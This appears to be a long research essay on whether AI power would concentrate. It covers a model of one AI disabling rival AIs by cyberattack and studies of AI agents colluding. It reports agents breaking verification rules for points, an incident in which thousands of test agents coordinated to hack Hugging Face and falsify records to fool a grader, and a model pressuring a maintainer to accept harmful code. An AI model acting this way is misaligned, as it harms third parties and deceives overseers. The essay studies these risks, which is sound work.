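The Cherokee are a harder case for the view that law can keep the peace. By 1828 they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. Georgia claimed authority over their territory, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that the state's laws had no force there. Georgia gave away the land by lottery anyway. In 1838 soldiers drove out about 16,000 Cherokee, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died. The settlers wanted land for cotton and gold, and had enslaved people to work it. White Georgians had no reason to fear for their own farms, because everyone understood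 that land was being taken on the basis of race. Assadi may be right that the removal was bad for the United States as a whole. But the people who received the land gained from it, and they had pressed for the removal.

In Tasmania, settlers wanted pasture for sheep and had convicts to look after them. They fought a war with the Aboriginal Tasmanians in the 1820s and early 1830s. Assadi's claim that nobody could negotiate is doubtful. The historian Henry Reynolds has argued that the survivors laid down their arms under an agreement with the colonial government. The government then sent them to Flinders Island, where most of them died. In 1846 several of the remaining islanders wrote to Queen Victoria that they had given up their country freely and that the government had not kept its side of the bargain. Their descendants live in Tasmania today. If Reynolds is right, the two sides could talk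 and reached a deal, but the weaker side had no way to enforce it. That is more worrying than Assadi's version, because humans will be able to talk to AIs.

In these three cases, what people kept seems to have depended more on whether the conquerors needed them than on respect for property. That supports Salib and Goldstein's emphasis on labour and counts against Assadi's hope that property rights can hold without it. Three cases can't settle the matter, and all of them were conquests by outsiders, whereas Assadi expects AIs to develop within human law over decades. But adopting much of American law did not protect the Cherokee.

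### What would show that property holds

Evidence that AIs respect human property has to come from how they treat owners whom they no longer need and who could not fight back. Ordinary success in business would not be enough. If AIs pay their debts to humans while humans own the data centres and can switch the AIs off, they could be acting out of respect for property or simple prudence.

Experiments could give an early indication of which view is right. Researchers could let AI agents of different abilities trade over many rounds, then have one group stop producing while it still owned a large share of the wealth, and let the others vote on whether to take it. If Assadi is right, the others should be less willing to take the wealth when they know that better agents will soon replace them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it should matter much more whether the idle owners are humans or AIs.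 Researchers could also let some agents read one another's instructions, to see whether those agents become more willing to rob outsiders. However, today's models have read a great deal about theft and fairness, so they might behave well for reasons that would not apply to very different systems.

If AIs do acquire property, the first owners with nothing left to offer others may be old AIs. Suppose a model earned money for five years before newer models made it obsolete. If they left its savings alone for decades, Assadi's account of why the strong spare the obsolete would be much more plausible. But the newer models might do this only because the old one was also an AI. It would be stronger evidence if a human with nothing to offer sued a powerful AI for something valuable, won, and received it, even though no human could have forced the AI to hand it over.

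## Will one system or many hold power?

AIs can trade, conspire or keep one another in check only if several of them exist at once. The first very capable AI might prevent this by disabling its rivals before they could defend themselves. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defence model of this possibility, the outcome depends on how long a few steps take.

### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

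Two AIs appear one after the other. Each goes through a takeoff, which begins when the AI comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disables any rival that has not finished its defence. The model has four quantities:

- Takeoff time (*TT*) is the length of the takeoff, which is the same for both AIs.
- Lag time (*LT*) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
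- Attack time (*AT*) is how long the leader needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (*DT*) is how long the follower needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes at *TT + AT* and the defence is ready at *LT + TT + DT*. The leader therefore wins, and one power results, when

*AT < LT + DT*

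If both AIs take equally long to take off, the length of takeoff doesn't affect how much time the leader has to attack. If both takeoffs lasted a year longer, the attack and the defence would both come a year later. This is surprising, since Yudkowsky and Hanson argued at length about how fast an AI could improve itself. But if the follower's takeoff were 40 days shorter than the leader's, the leader would have 40 fewer days to attack.

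The condition favours the attacker. When an attack takes as long as a defence, any lag is enough for the leader to win.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest treating them as random quantities that follow bell curves. Suppose the lag averages 50 days with a standard deviation of 10, the attack 60 days with a standard deviation of 20, and the defence 30 days with a standard deviation of 10. If the three are independent, the leader's margin

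*M = LT + DT − AT*

also follows a bell curve. Its mean is 50 + 30 − 60 = 20 days and its standard deviation is √(10² + 10² + 20²), or about 24.5 days. One power results when *M* is above zero, which has a probability of 79 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the standard deviations alone:

| Change to the example | Mean margin | Chance of one power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 79% |
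| The attack takes 120 days instead of 60 | −40 days | 5% |
| The lag is 10 days instead of 50 | −20 days | 21% |
| The defence takes 10 days instead of 30 | 0 days | 50% |
| Attack and defence both take half as long again | 5 days | 58% |

The last row shows the effect of keeping resources such as chips from both AIs. This leaves the lag unchanged and slows attack and defence by the same proportion, which delays the attacker more because its task is longer.

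Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect the leader to win. In one of their examples, rivals probably trail the leader by months, while attack and defence take days, and they put the chance that one system ends up holding power at 92 percent or more. That estimate depends almost entirely on the guess that an AI could permanently disable a rival within days.

### What happens when the assumptions change

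The simple model makes eight assumptions:

- The leader can only attack and the follower can only defend.
- Both do so as soon as they can.
- Each knows whether it is ahead or behind.
- There are only two AIs.
- An attack always succeeds against an AI without a finished defence and always fails against one with it.
- There is only one round.
- Neither AI knows what the other has decided when it makes its own choice.
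- The AIs cannot avoid a fight by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four in detail. If the leader can choose not to attack, it compares the value of winning (*V*), of failing (*F*) and of leaving its rival alone (*N*). It attacks when its chance of success *p* satisfies

*p > (N − F) / (V − F)*

If the leading AI values winning at 100, peace at 60 and failure at 50, attacking is worthwhile when its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If failure is worth nothing, that chance must be above 60 percent. Other AIs could make failure worse by refusing to trade with a failed attacker. The follower should almost always defend, because losing everything is much worse than wasting effort on an unneeded defence.

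Letting both AIs choose their roles changes little. The follower can now attack, but it wins only if *LT + AT < DT*, and in the example above *LT + AT* is 110 days while *DT* is 30. The leader can now defend, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it rarely will, because they consider a failed attack about as good for the leader as a successful defence. That seems to underestimate the risk of attacking, since a failed attack might provoke a counterattack on a leader that has no defence.

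An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend. Suppose it is certain that it and its rival are six months apart but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. If it prepares an attack and turns out to be behind, its rival may destroy it before the attack is ready.

Adding more AIs also favours defence, because the leader must defeat every rival to become the only power. If it had a 79 percent chance of defeating each rival, independent of the others, its chance of defeating three would be about 50 percent, and of defeating ten about 10 percent. But if the rivals ran on the same software, a single flaw might let the leader into all of them, so the variety of AIs matters as well as the number.

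Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' abilities, which seems to conflict with Fearon's theory that uncertainty about strength can cause wars. The two arguments make different assumptions about bargaining. If AIs can't make deals, secrecy only makes an attack riskier, but if they can, secrecy may prevent a deal that would have kept the peace. How much AIs should know about their rivals therefore depends largely on whether they can trust one another.

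The remaining assumptions get only a brief discussion. Takeoff speed matters again once a stronger attacker is more likely to win. Bostrom imagined a project that takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A rival six months behind would still be three months short of that turning point when the leader finished. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that the leader's chance of winning could be

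*P = C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)*

where *C₁* and *C₂* are the computing power that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict, and *m* says how much an advantage counts. Suppose *m* is 1 and the leader is 50 days ahead. If each side's computing power doubles every 100 days, the leader has 1.4 times as much as the follower and a 59 percent chance of winning. If it doubles every 10 days, the leader has 32 times as much and a 97 percent chance.

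A world of many powers could be temporary if the competition lasts more than one round. If one AI had a 10 percent chance each year of finding a successful attack on all the others, the chance of a single power emerging within ten years would be 65 percent.

The model doesn't cover a fight between an AI and humans. Humans don't go through a takeoff, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect such a fight to look more like a conventional war than a contest between hackers. So even if two AIs both survive, they may leave humans with nothing.

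### How long leads last

Public rankings of AI models suggest that leads have become short. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. First place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

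Some of these changes happened when a company's new model overtook its old one. Globaia, which runs a dashboard based on Epoch AI's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the lead passed from one company to another. That is about once every three months since early 2024, so companies stay ahead longer than individual models do.

Developers who let anyone download their models' weights are further behind. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best of these open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It measured the lag from the most recent leading model that was not significantly better than the open one. The average lag was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier model. The real gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers could not prepare for.

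Countries are further apart in AI than companies are. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. A company that pulls ahead may have only weeks to use its lead, but a government that took over all the American laboratories would have months. These lags are therefore weaker evidence against one state becoming dominant than against one company doing so.

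None of these figures measures *LT*. Suppose company A finishes a model in January and uses it for its own research until releasing it in June. Company B finishes an equally good model in April and releases it in May. The public would think B was a month ahead, although A finished three months earlier. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, describes companies that release something every two to six weeks while holding back stronger models.

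In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, an AI also counts as released once it is pursuing its own goals, even if nobody can buy it. This could happen inside a company's data centre months before customers see a new model. Lag could also grow at the stage where it matters most. Today's followers can study the leader's products and copy some of what they do, but they couldn't learn this way from a model that its owner kept secret. A sudden jump in ability could also keep the leader ahead for much longer than past gaps suggest.

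### How long attack and defence would take

Anyone seeking sole power could try to stop their rivals in several ways, but some would take too long. A company with a two-month lead can't wait for the next election to bring in a friendly government that will ban its competitors. Buying up the world's chips or hiring away every good researcher would probably also take longer than two months. A cyberattack could be much quicker. The leader might delete a rival's model, or introduce small errors into its training code so that the next model turned out badly and nobody knew why.

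Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace when both sides spend little. If a program has many flaws and each side finds one, they have probably found different ones, so the attacker gets in. If both sides spend enough, the defender may find and fix nearly all the flaws first. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, proposed in 2019 that growing investment can shift the advantage from attack to defence in this way.

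A simple calculation shows how much investment this might take. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability *f*. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has a probability of

*1 − (1 − f(1 − f))¹⁰⁰*

| Share of flaws each side finds (*f*) | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 10% | over 99.9% |
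| 90% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws in a system, the attacker benefits at first. Suppose the system has 100 flaws. If each side finds 99 percent of them, the defenders are no safer than if each side had found 1 percent, because they still miss one flaw on average and the attacker almost certainly knows about it. Heavy investment favours defence only once the defenders have found almost all the flaws, which they can do sooner if they start first. If they find 99.9 percent while the attacker finds half, the attacker has only a 5 percent chance of knowing a flaw they missed.

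Developers can give defenders such a head start. In 2026, Anthropic let partner organisations use its model Claude Mythos to find and fix flaws before it offered the model to the public. But nobody knows how many flaws remain, and finding a flaw doesn't repair every computer that has it. A hospital may run a scanner on old software for years because installing the new version would take the machine out of service.

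The defenders also had this time because Anthropic chose to give it to them. An AI that wanted to disable its rivals would not let them use it first to look for flaws. More relevant evidence would come from defenders who have only an older model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest engineers repair as many flaws as possible in an AI's systems before its takeoff, which would shorten its defence time. This work would be useful even if no AI attacked another, since it would also make human institutions harder to hack.

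### Whether a lead would grow

A leader with a small advantage might turn it into a large one by using its AI to do AI research, but each round of improvement would have to be quick. Developers have recently needed about three to six months to train a new model, so a company 50 days ahead might not finish its next model before a rival matched its current one. It could improve faster by working on the programs around its model, or by finding ways for the model to learn without a full training run.

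The returns to research matter as well. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth analysed them in 2025 with *r*, the parameter that Assadi also relies on (doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research effort). Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research goes faster in proportion to the efficiency of their software. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

*2^(1/r − 1)*

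times as long as the one before. With *r* at 1.2, each takes about 11 percent less time, and with *r* at 0.8, about 19 percent more. In the next table, the first doubling takes 100 days, and the follower goes through the same process 50 days after the leader:

| *r* | Time the leader needs for ten doublings | Leader's efficiency at that point, relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.7 years | 1.07 times |
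| 1 | 2.7 years | 1.4 times |
| 1.2 | 1.7 years | 2.6 times |

The follower is always 50 days behind, but that delay amounts to a growing gap in capability when *r* is above 1 and a shrinking one when it is below 1. Davidson and Eth thought *r* could well be above 1. Assadi expects it to be lower when the stock of chips is fixed, and a million extra AI researchers might indeed add little if they had to share the same chips to test their ideas.

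Even with *r* above 1, the process would eventually stop, because software can only become so efficient. The follower would then catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage. An AI that is better at research also isn't necessarily better at getting its way. Among humans, the cleverest people seldom run countries, though politicians and generals are probably cleverer than average.

AIs can already do long pieces of engineering. Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built a test called MirrorCode in which AIs work for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best model had scored 56 percent by July. But a rebuilt program is easier to check than a better way to train a model, so the score doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research.

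People's own impressions of how much AI helps them aren't reliable either. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to be careful with companies' estimates of their own gains from AI.

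Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has not repeatedly doubled in pace, as one would expect if AIs were speeding up their own development. Epoch AI found that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, rising 90 percent to about 15 points a year. But that was when developers started to train models to reason step by step, before AIs could do much research themselves. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Globaia gives the top score in late 2026 as 174. That is roughly 18 to 21 points a year, which is faster than 15 but well short of the 30 that a second doubling would have produced.

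The index's steady rise is fairly good evidence that no runaway process had begun by then, but weaker evidence about what comes next. Nobody knows how much harder each extra point is to gain, so research could be speeding up or slowing down even while the index rises steadily. The index also covers mostly models that the public can use, so if a company's secret models were improving much faster than its products, the index would show this late.

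### Why there might be few powers anyway

A single AI could also become dominant without attacking its rivals. If all AIs grow at the same rate, the leader's share of the world's resources stays the same, but if larger ones grow faster, that share keeps rising until the leader's rivals no longer matter. Human organisations rarely become that dominant, partly because they get harder to run as they grow.

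Large companies save money by spreading fixed costs over more customers, but their employees have aims of their own, so the companies spend money on managers and audits and lose money to office politics. These costs limit how large companies can grow. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI could remove much of this limit. A company whose workers were all copies of one AI, loyal to the same person, would avoid most of the costs of conflicting aims. Dai thought a country might even put its whole economy under one AI to outcompete countries that didn't.

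Suppose each worker adds a value *v* and each pair of workers costs the company *k* in misunderstandings and rivalry. A company with *n* workers then earns

*vn − kn(n − 1)/2*

and earns the most when *n* is about *v/k*. If a worker adds $100,000 a year and each pair costs $10, the best size is about 10,000 workers. If copies of an AI cut the cost of each pair to 10 cents, it is a million, and if they cut it to zero, there is no limit.

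In practice, copies of one model would not coordinate perfectly, because copies with different jobs have different information and may reach different conclusions. Payne's war games showed that copies will fight when they have opposing roles. A huge organisation made of copies could also fail all at once because of a single flaw. Governments might break up a company that grew too large, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911. If several companies could grow in this way, the result might be four or five giants. Dai's argument is therefore a better reason to expect few powers than to expect only one, though the giants might then merge their goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

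Computing power is already more concentrated than a ranking of models suggests. If two companies have equally good models but one has a tenth of the chips, that company can run only a tenth as many copies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI systems it identified, and China about 15 percent. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and much has changed since.

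Economists sometimes measure concentration by the effective number of competitors,

*N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)*,

where *s₁*, *s₂* and so on are the competitors' shares. Four equal competitors give an *N* of 4. The shares that Pilz and colleagues found give about 1.7 countries. So a dozen companies may have good models while fewer than two countries, in this sense, have the chips to run them on a large scale.

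Several AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which could cut them off. This makes it harder for one AI company to dominate the others on its own, but easier for a government that controls the cloud providers to dominate the AI companies.

### What would point to one power or to many

Each quantity in the model could move in either direction over the next few years, and outsiders could observe some of the changes:

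| Quantity | Would point to one power | Would point to many powers |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | One company stays ahead for a year, and inspectors find that its secret models are further ahead than its products. | Companies keep overtaking one another every few months, including with models they haven't released. |
| Attack and defence | New models break into systems within days, and owners take months to repair them. | Systems that last year's models defend hold out against this year's models. |
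| Returns to research | Progress doubles in pace and then doubles again, though the company has no more chips than before. | Progress speeds up only when companies add chips. |
| Size | Companies run by AI keep growing more profitable as they buy up others. | Companies run by AI still split up or hire outside firms, as human ones do. |
| Computing power | One company or government controls more than half of the world's AI chips. | New chip makers and data centres in several countries reduce the largest share. |

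Attack and defence times are the least understood quantities, but researchers could measure them directly. They could copy a company's network, let a six-month-old AI prepare the network's defences, and have the newest AI attack it. If they repeated this with each new generation and recorded how long both sides took, they would learn whether *AT* was falling faster than *DT*. The test would have to run on computers isolated from outside networks, since an AI capable enough to make the test useful might also be able to escape.

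## Do AI agents side with one another against people?

The number of separate powers depends on whether different AIs act together when it matters. In 2026 researchers and companies reported several cases in which AI agents broke rules together, and some press accounts called this a conspiracy. But agents can break a rule together for different reasons, and only some of these would make them allies against humans.

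Suppose one AI writes a clinic's medicine orders and another checks them, and an order for ten times the right dose gets through. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Similar behaviour without contact.** Both AIs misread the same line in the doctor's notes, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.
- **Cooperation for a shared reward.** The clinic scores both AIs on how many orders they complete, so the checker lets the order pass.
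- **Preference for AI partners.** The checker trusts or favours the other AI, and would have stopped the same order if a human had written it.
- **A common aim against humans.** Both AIs want to weaken people, and this order is a way to do it.

The patient is in equal danger in all four cases, but the clinic would need different remedies. It could use a different model as the checker in the first case and change the scoring in the second. Only a preference for AI partners or a common aim against humans would be class solidarity, meaning that AIs side with each other because they are AIs.

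### Acting alike without contact

When they can't communicate, models from the same family settle on the same choice more often than other models do (Aharon and colleagues, cited in Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion*, 2026). This could matter in markets too. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies in theory how two competing sellers could collude because both let the same model set their prices.

Agents that act independently can look as if they are cooperating. If two agents each break a rule 81 percent of the time and ignore each other, both will break it in about 66 percent of rounds. In one prominent study of collusion between agents, both broke the rule in 66 percent of rounds, so this figure alone can't show that they cooperated. To tell whether they did, we need to know how they behaved when their situation changed.

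### Cooperation for a shared reward

That study is *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and Yang of Stanford and Georgia Tech. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita describes the experiment in *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*. Pairs of agents did ten tasks in a row, such as testing code or extracting data. After each task they discussed their work in a chat, then each accepted or rejected the other's result. They earned points for correct verdicts, but the rules let an agent accept a result only after reading the complete record of its partner's work. These records averaged 5,289 characters and the chat allowed at most 1,000 per round, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything.

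Following the rules meant giving up many points, because the agents did 85 to 94 percent of their tasks correctly. If a partner is right 90 percent of the time and a correct verdict earns 10 points, an agent averages 9 points by accepting and 1 by rejecting.

Across ten models, both agents broke the rule at some point in 94 percent of the series, and breaking it became normal practice in 79 percent. Gemini-3.7-Flash agents openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90 percent of trials. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the most common pattern was for one agent to take the risk first and the other to follow after seeing that it was beneficial. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 mostly decided to ignore the rule separately, without discussing it, which is closer to similar behaviour than to cooperation.

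When the researchers rewarded the agents for accepting work whether or not it was correct, collusion between the Gemini agents fell from 72 percent to zero, so they were not simply maximising points. Rzeczpospolita explains that they broke the rule only when they could justify doing so as a way to judge the work correctly. They may also have recognised the new reward as a bribe. Either way, agents loyal to each other would have had no reason to stop colluding, since accepting the work now always earned points.

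Cahyono used the same kind of task to find out what keeps collusion going once it has started. The experiment took 15 pairs from each of three models, all of which had already begun to collude, and continued each pair's history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then accepted work they had not properly checked:

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
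|---|---|---|---|
| The reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude. So the reward was needed to start the collusion, but the agents' memory of their earlier actions could sustain it.

This persistence looks more like habit than loyalty to a partner. Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy after the reward stopped. The newcomers rejected all unchecked work, but the old colluders still accepted 56 to 99 percent of the newcomers' work, depending on the model. In a separate run, Cahyono told the GPT-6-Luna colluders that they had a new partner. They accepted 73 percent of its work, the same as when they didn't know, and never mentioned the new partner in their reasons.

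The colluders also did not cover for a partner's mistakes. When Cahyono let the agents send complete records and planted faults in one agent's work, the other accepted only 2 of 135 faulty results. An agent protecting its partner would probably have accepted more. Cahyono tested only a few models on one main type of task, so agents doing other tasks might behave differently.

Agents will also cooperate at the expense of other AIs. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), some agents in a competition secretly worked together to gain an advantage over the rest. Loyalty to AIs in general would not explain this, since the agents they worked against were also AIs.

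### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger group of agents worked together in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, to examine what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

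OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Most of these agents were trying to get a passing score on a task they could not do. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve in the required way. The agents believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and fail them if they cheated, so they looked for a way to fool it. They hoped to learn at Hugging Face how the grader worked. OpenAI had not set up this check, and the agents already had a simpler way to cheat that would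 have worked.

The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get passwords or computer access that agents could share | 66 |
| To look around for anything useful | 44 |
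| Another agent had given it the job | 25 |
| To help its peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but the list includes no wish to harm Hugging Face or weaken humans. The attack fits mainly under cooperation for a shared reward, in the loose sense that each agent was trying to pass its own test and the same discovery could help all of them.

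Some agents did more for the group than this explains. They shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks and passed on their notes before their time ran out. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent try to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own attempt, so the others could learn from the results. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

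A small calculation shows why such a sacrifice may require very little concern for others. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of passing its own test, and an experiment that ends its attempt would raise the chances of *n* other agents by *g* each. If it gives another agent's success a weight *w* compared with its own, it should volunteer when

*w · n · g > p*

If the experiment raises the chances of 300 agents by one percentage point each, *n · g* is 3. An agent with a 1 percent chance of passing should then volunteer if it cares about another agent's success at least a three-hundredth as much as its own. An agent with a 60 percent chance would have to care at least a fifth as much. Many of the volunteers had little time left or believed that the grader would fail them anyway, so their volunteering is weak evidence of solidarity. One agent suggested a type of experiment to the others, then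 withdrew from its own experiment when it decided that the risk to its score was too high.

### Why the agents followed one another

Many agents joined the attack after a large group had already begun it. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined it.

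That share would probably be lower among agents in general, because the agents that found the others had usually received an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 were at most 6 percent of them. The other agents didn't refuse to join, since most presumably never knew about the messages, but we can't assume they would have behaved the same way.

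Training may also explain why agents took orders from one another. AI companies train models to work in teams, with one agent assigning jobs to the others. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important part in making the agents defer to others. An agent with this habit might obey a human's message in the same way. The agents at Hugging Face had no human colleague on their message board, so the incident can't show whether they would have preferred an AI to a human.

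Other features of the test made the attack more likely. Many agents ran at the same time and could work for days. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests so that it could measure hacking skills, and Anderson says it had also disabled its monitoring. The main model was unusually persistent, and one lesson in OpenAI's technical report on the incident is that persistence is useful but can make misalignment worse. But agents had been using similar message boards during training since May, so their behavior was not just a reaction to one badly designed test.

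The group sometimes restrained its members as well. One agent asked the others for permission to email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Agents also interfered with one another, and towards the end some began to sign their messages so that others could not impersonate them.

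No agent warned a human, and when the investigators searched about 1,300 records of agents' work, they found only between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. This is discouraging for Davidson's hope that one AI in a plot would inform on the rest, but he had in mind an AI that would be rewarded for informing, and nobody had offered these agents a reward.

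The agents' silence doesn't show that they wanted to deceive people. They worked hard to falsify the records of what they had done, but their reasoning about this nearly always concerned the grader and rarely mentioned hiding anything from humans. In a few cases, they did give harmful material on Hugging Face a harmless-sounding description, which could have misled the site's staff.

These conclusions depend on what the agents wrote as they reasoned, which may leave out some of their motives. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could examine, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. In *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026), David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, also complained about the investigators' limited access. The material they didn't see could contain evidence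 of an agent with larger aims.

### Whether AIs prefer other AIs

The best evidence of a preference for AIs comes from experiments on text. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between items such as products or scientific papers, one described by a human and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the item described by the AI. The researchers warn that AIs making hiring or buying decisions could discriminate against humans in general without anyone intending it. For example, a person who wrote their own job application might lose to someone who had an AI write it.

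This preference might be for a style of writing rather than for AIs. An editor who likes short sentences will choose many texts by journalists without being loyal to journalists. AI text might also be better in some respects, which is why the researchers compared the models' choices with people's.

A model might also simply favour its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models which judge text can recognise and favour what they wrote themselves. To test for this, one has to allow for the fact that some models write better than others and some judges are more generous. Here is a made-up example, with the share of cases in which each judge prefers the AI's text to a human's:

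| | Text by model A | Text by model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 80% | 70% |
| **Judge B** | 75% | 65% |

Model A seems to favour itself, since it chooses its own text 10 points more often than B's. But B also chooses A's text 10 points more often than its own. The extra preference for one's own text is

*½ × [(80 − 70) − (75 − 65)] = 0*

so both judges merely agree that A writes better. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data from *AI-AI Bias* and found no detectable preference of this kind. The models seem to share a taste for AI writing, whichever model produced it.

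A shared taste among AIs for AI-written text is closer to class solidarity than an AI's preference for its own text, because it could benefit AIs as a group. But it would also benefit anyone who uses an AI to write, and it might disappear if AIs wrote more like humans. To show that AIs prefer AI partners, researchers would have to keep the text the same and change only what the AI judge believes about its author.

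The Hugging Face investigation offers another hint. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse them. Its analysis often took the point of view of the agent it was describing. In one case, an agent had sent Hugging Face malicious material under a harmless label, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no specific evidence that the model had lied, but could not rule it out.

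The model may have adopted the point of view of whatever it read. If so, it would have treated a human hacker just as kindly. The investigators did not compare the two, so the model's behavior isn't evidence that it prefers AIs, but it is a good reason to choose a different model as an investigator.

### Whether AIs share an aim against humans

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson's summary, during a test of hacking skills the model pressured a volunteer who maintains a public software project to accept harmful code. Copies of Mythos 5 also coordinated through public websites with agents from other runs of the test, and used accounts that other agents had created.

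The copies had similar tasks in similar tests, and one agent's work could save another some effort. That is enough to explain why they cooperated, without any hostility to people, even though the victim this time was human. Anderson considers this cooperation less serious than that in the OpenAI case. His summary includes little about the agents' reasons, so it can't rule out the other explanations.

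A spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 involved mixed coalitions, with people and copies of Claude on both sides. A group of hackers, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored, chose the targets and used many copies of Claude together to break into them. Anthropic then used Claude to help analyse the evidence. The hackers' copies cooperated because people had given them parts of the same job, which is closest to cooperation for a shared reward.

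The evidence so far that AIs side with one another against people is weak. Agents cooperated most when they could gain from it or had learnt to work in teams, and they did so against other AIs as well as humans. None of these cases shows a common aim against people. There is some evidence that models favour AI writing, but none here that they favour the AIs that wrote it.

The evidence that AIs *lack* such solidarity is not strong either. In most of these cases the agents never had to choose between an AI and a human, and nobody has observed what they would do if they could keep power for themselves. An AI with the aims Yudkowsky fears would also have good reason to hide them while humans could still switch it off.

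AI agents may be dangerous together even without solidarity. Hundreds of them attacked a company for the sake of a test score, within hours of learning that they could. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Anderson expects that if one copy of a model misbehaves in a situation, other copies in the same situation will probably misbehave too.

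### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could turn the clinic example into an experiment. A checker reads an order that another AI has written and that contains a dangerous mistake. In the basic version, the checker earns points for approving orders, knows that an AI wrote this one, and can see that a simulated patient would suffer. The researchers record how often it lets the mistake through, then change one condition at a time. The explanations predict different results:

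| Change | Similar behaviour | Shared reward | Preference for AI partners | Common aim against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checker writes its own order without seeing the other one. | Same mistake | Fewer mistakes | Fewer mistakes | Fewer mistakes |
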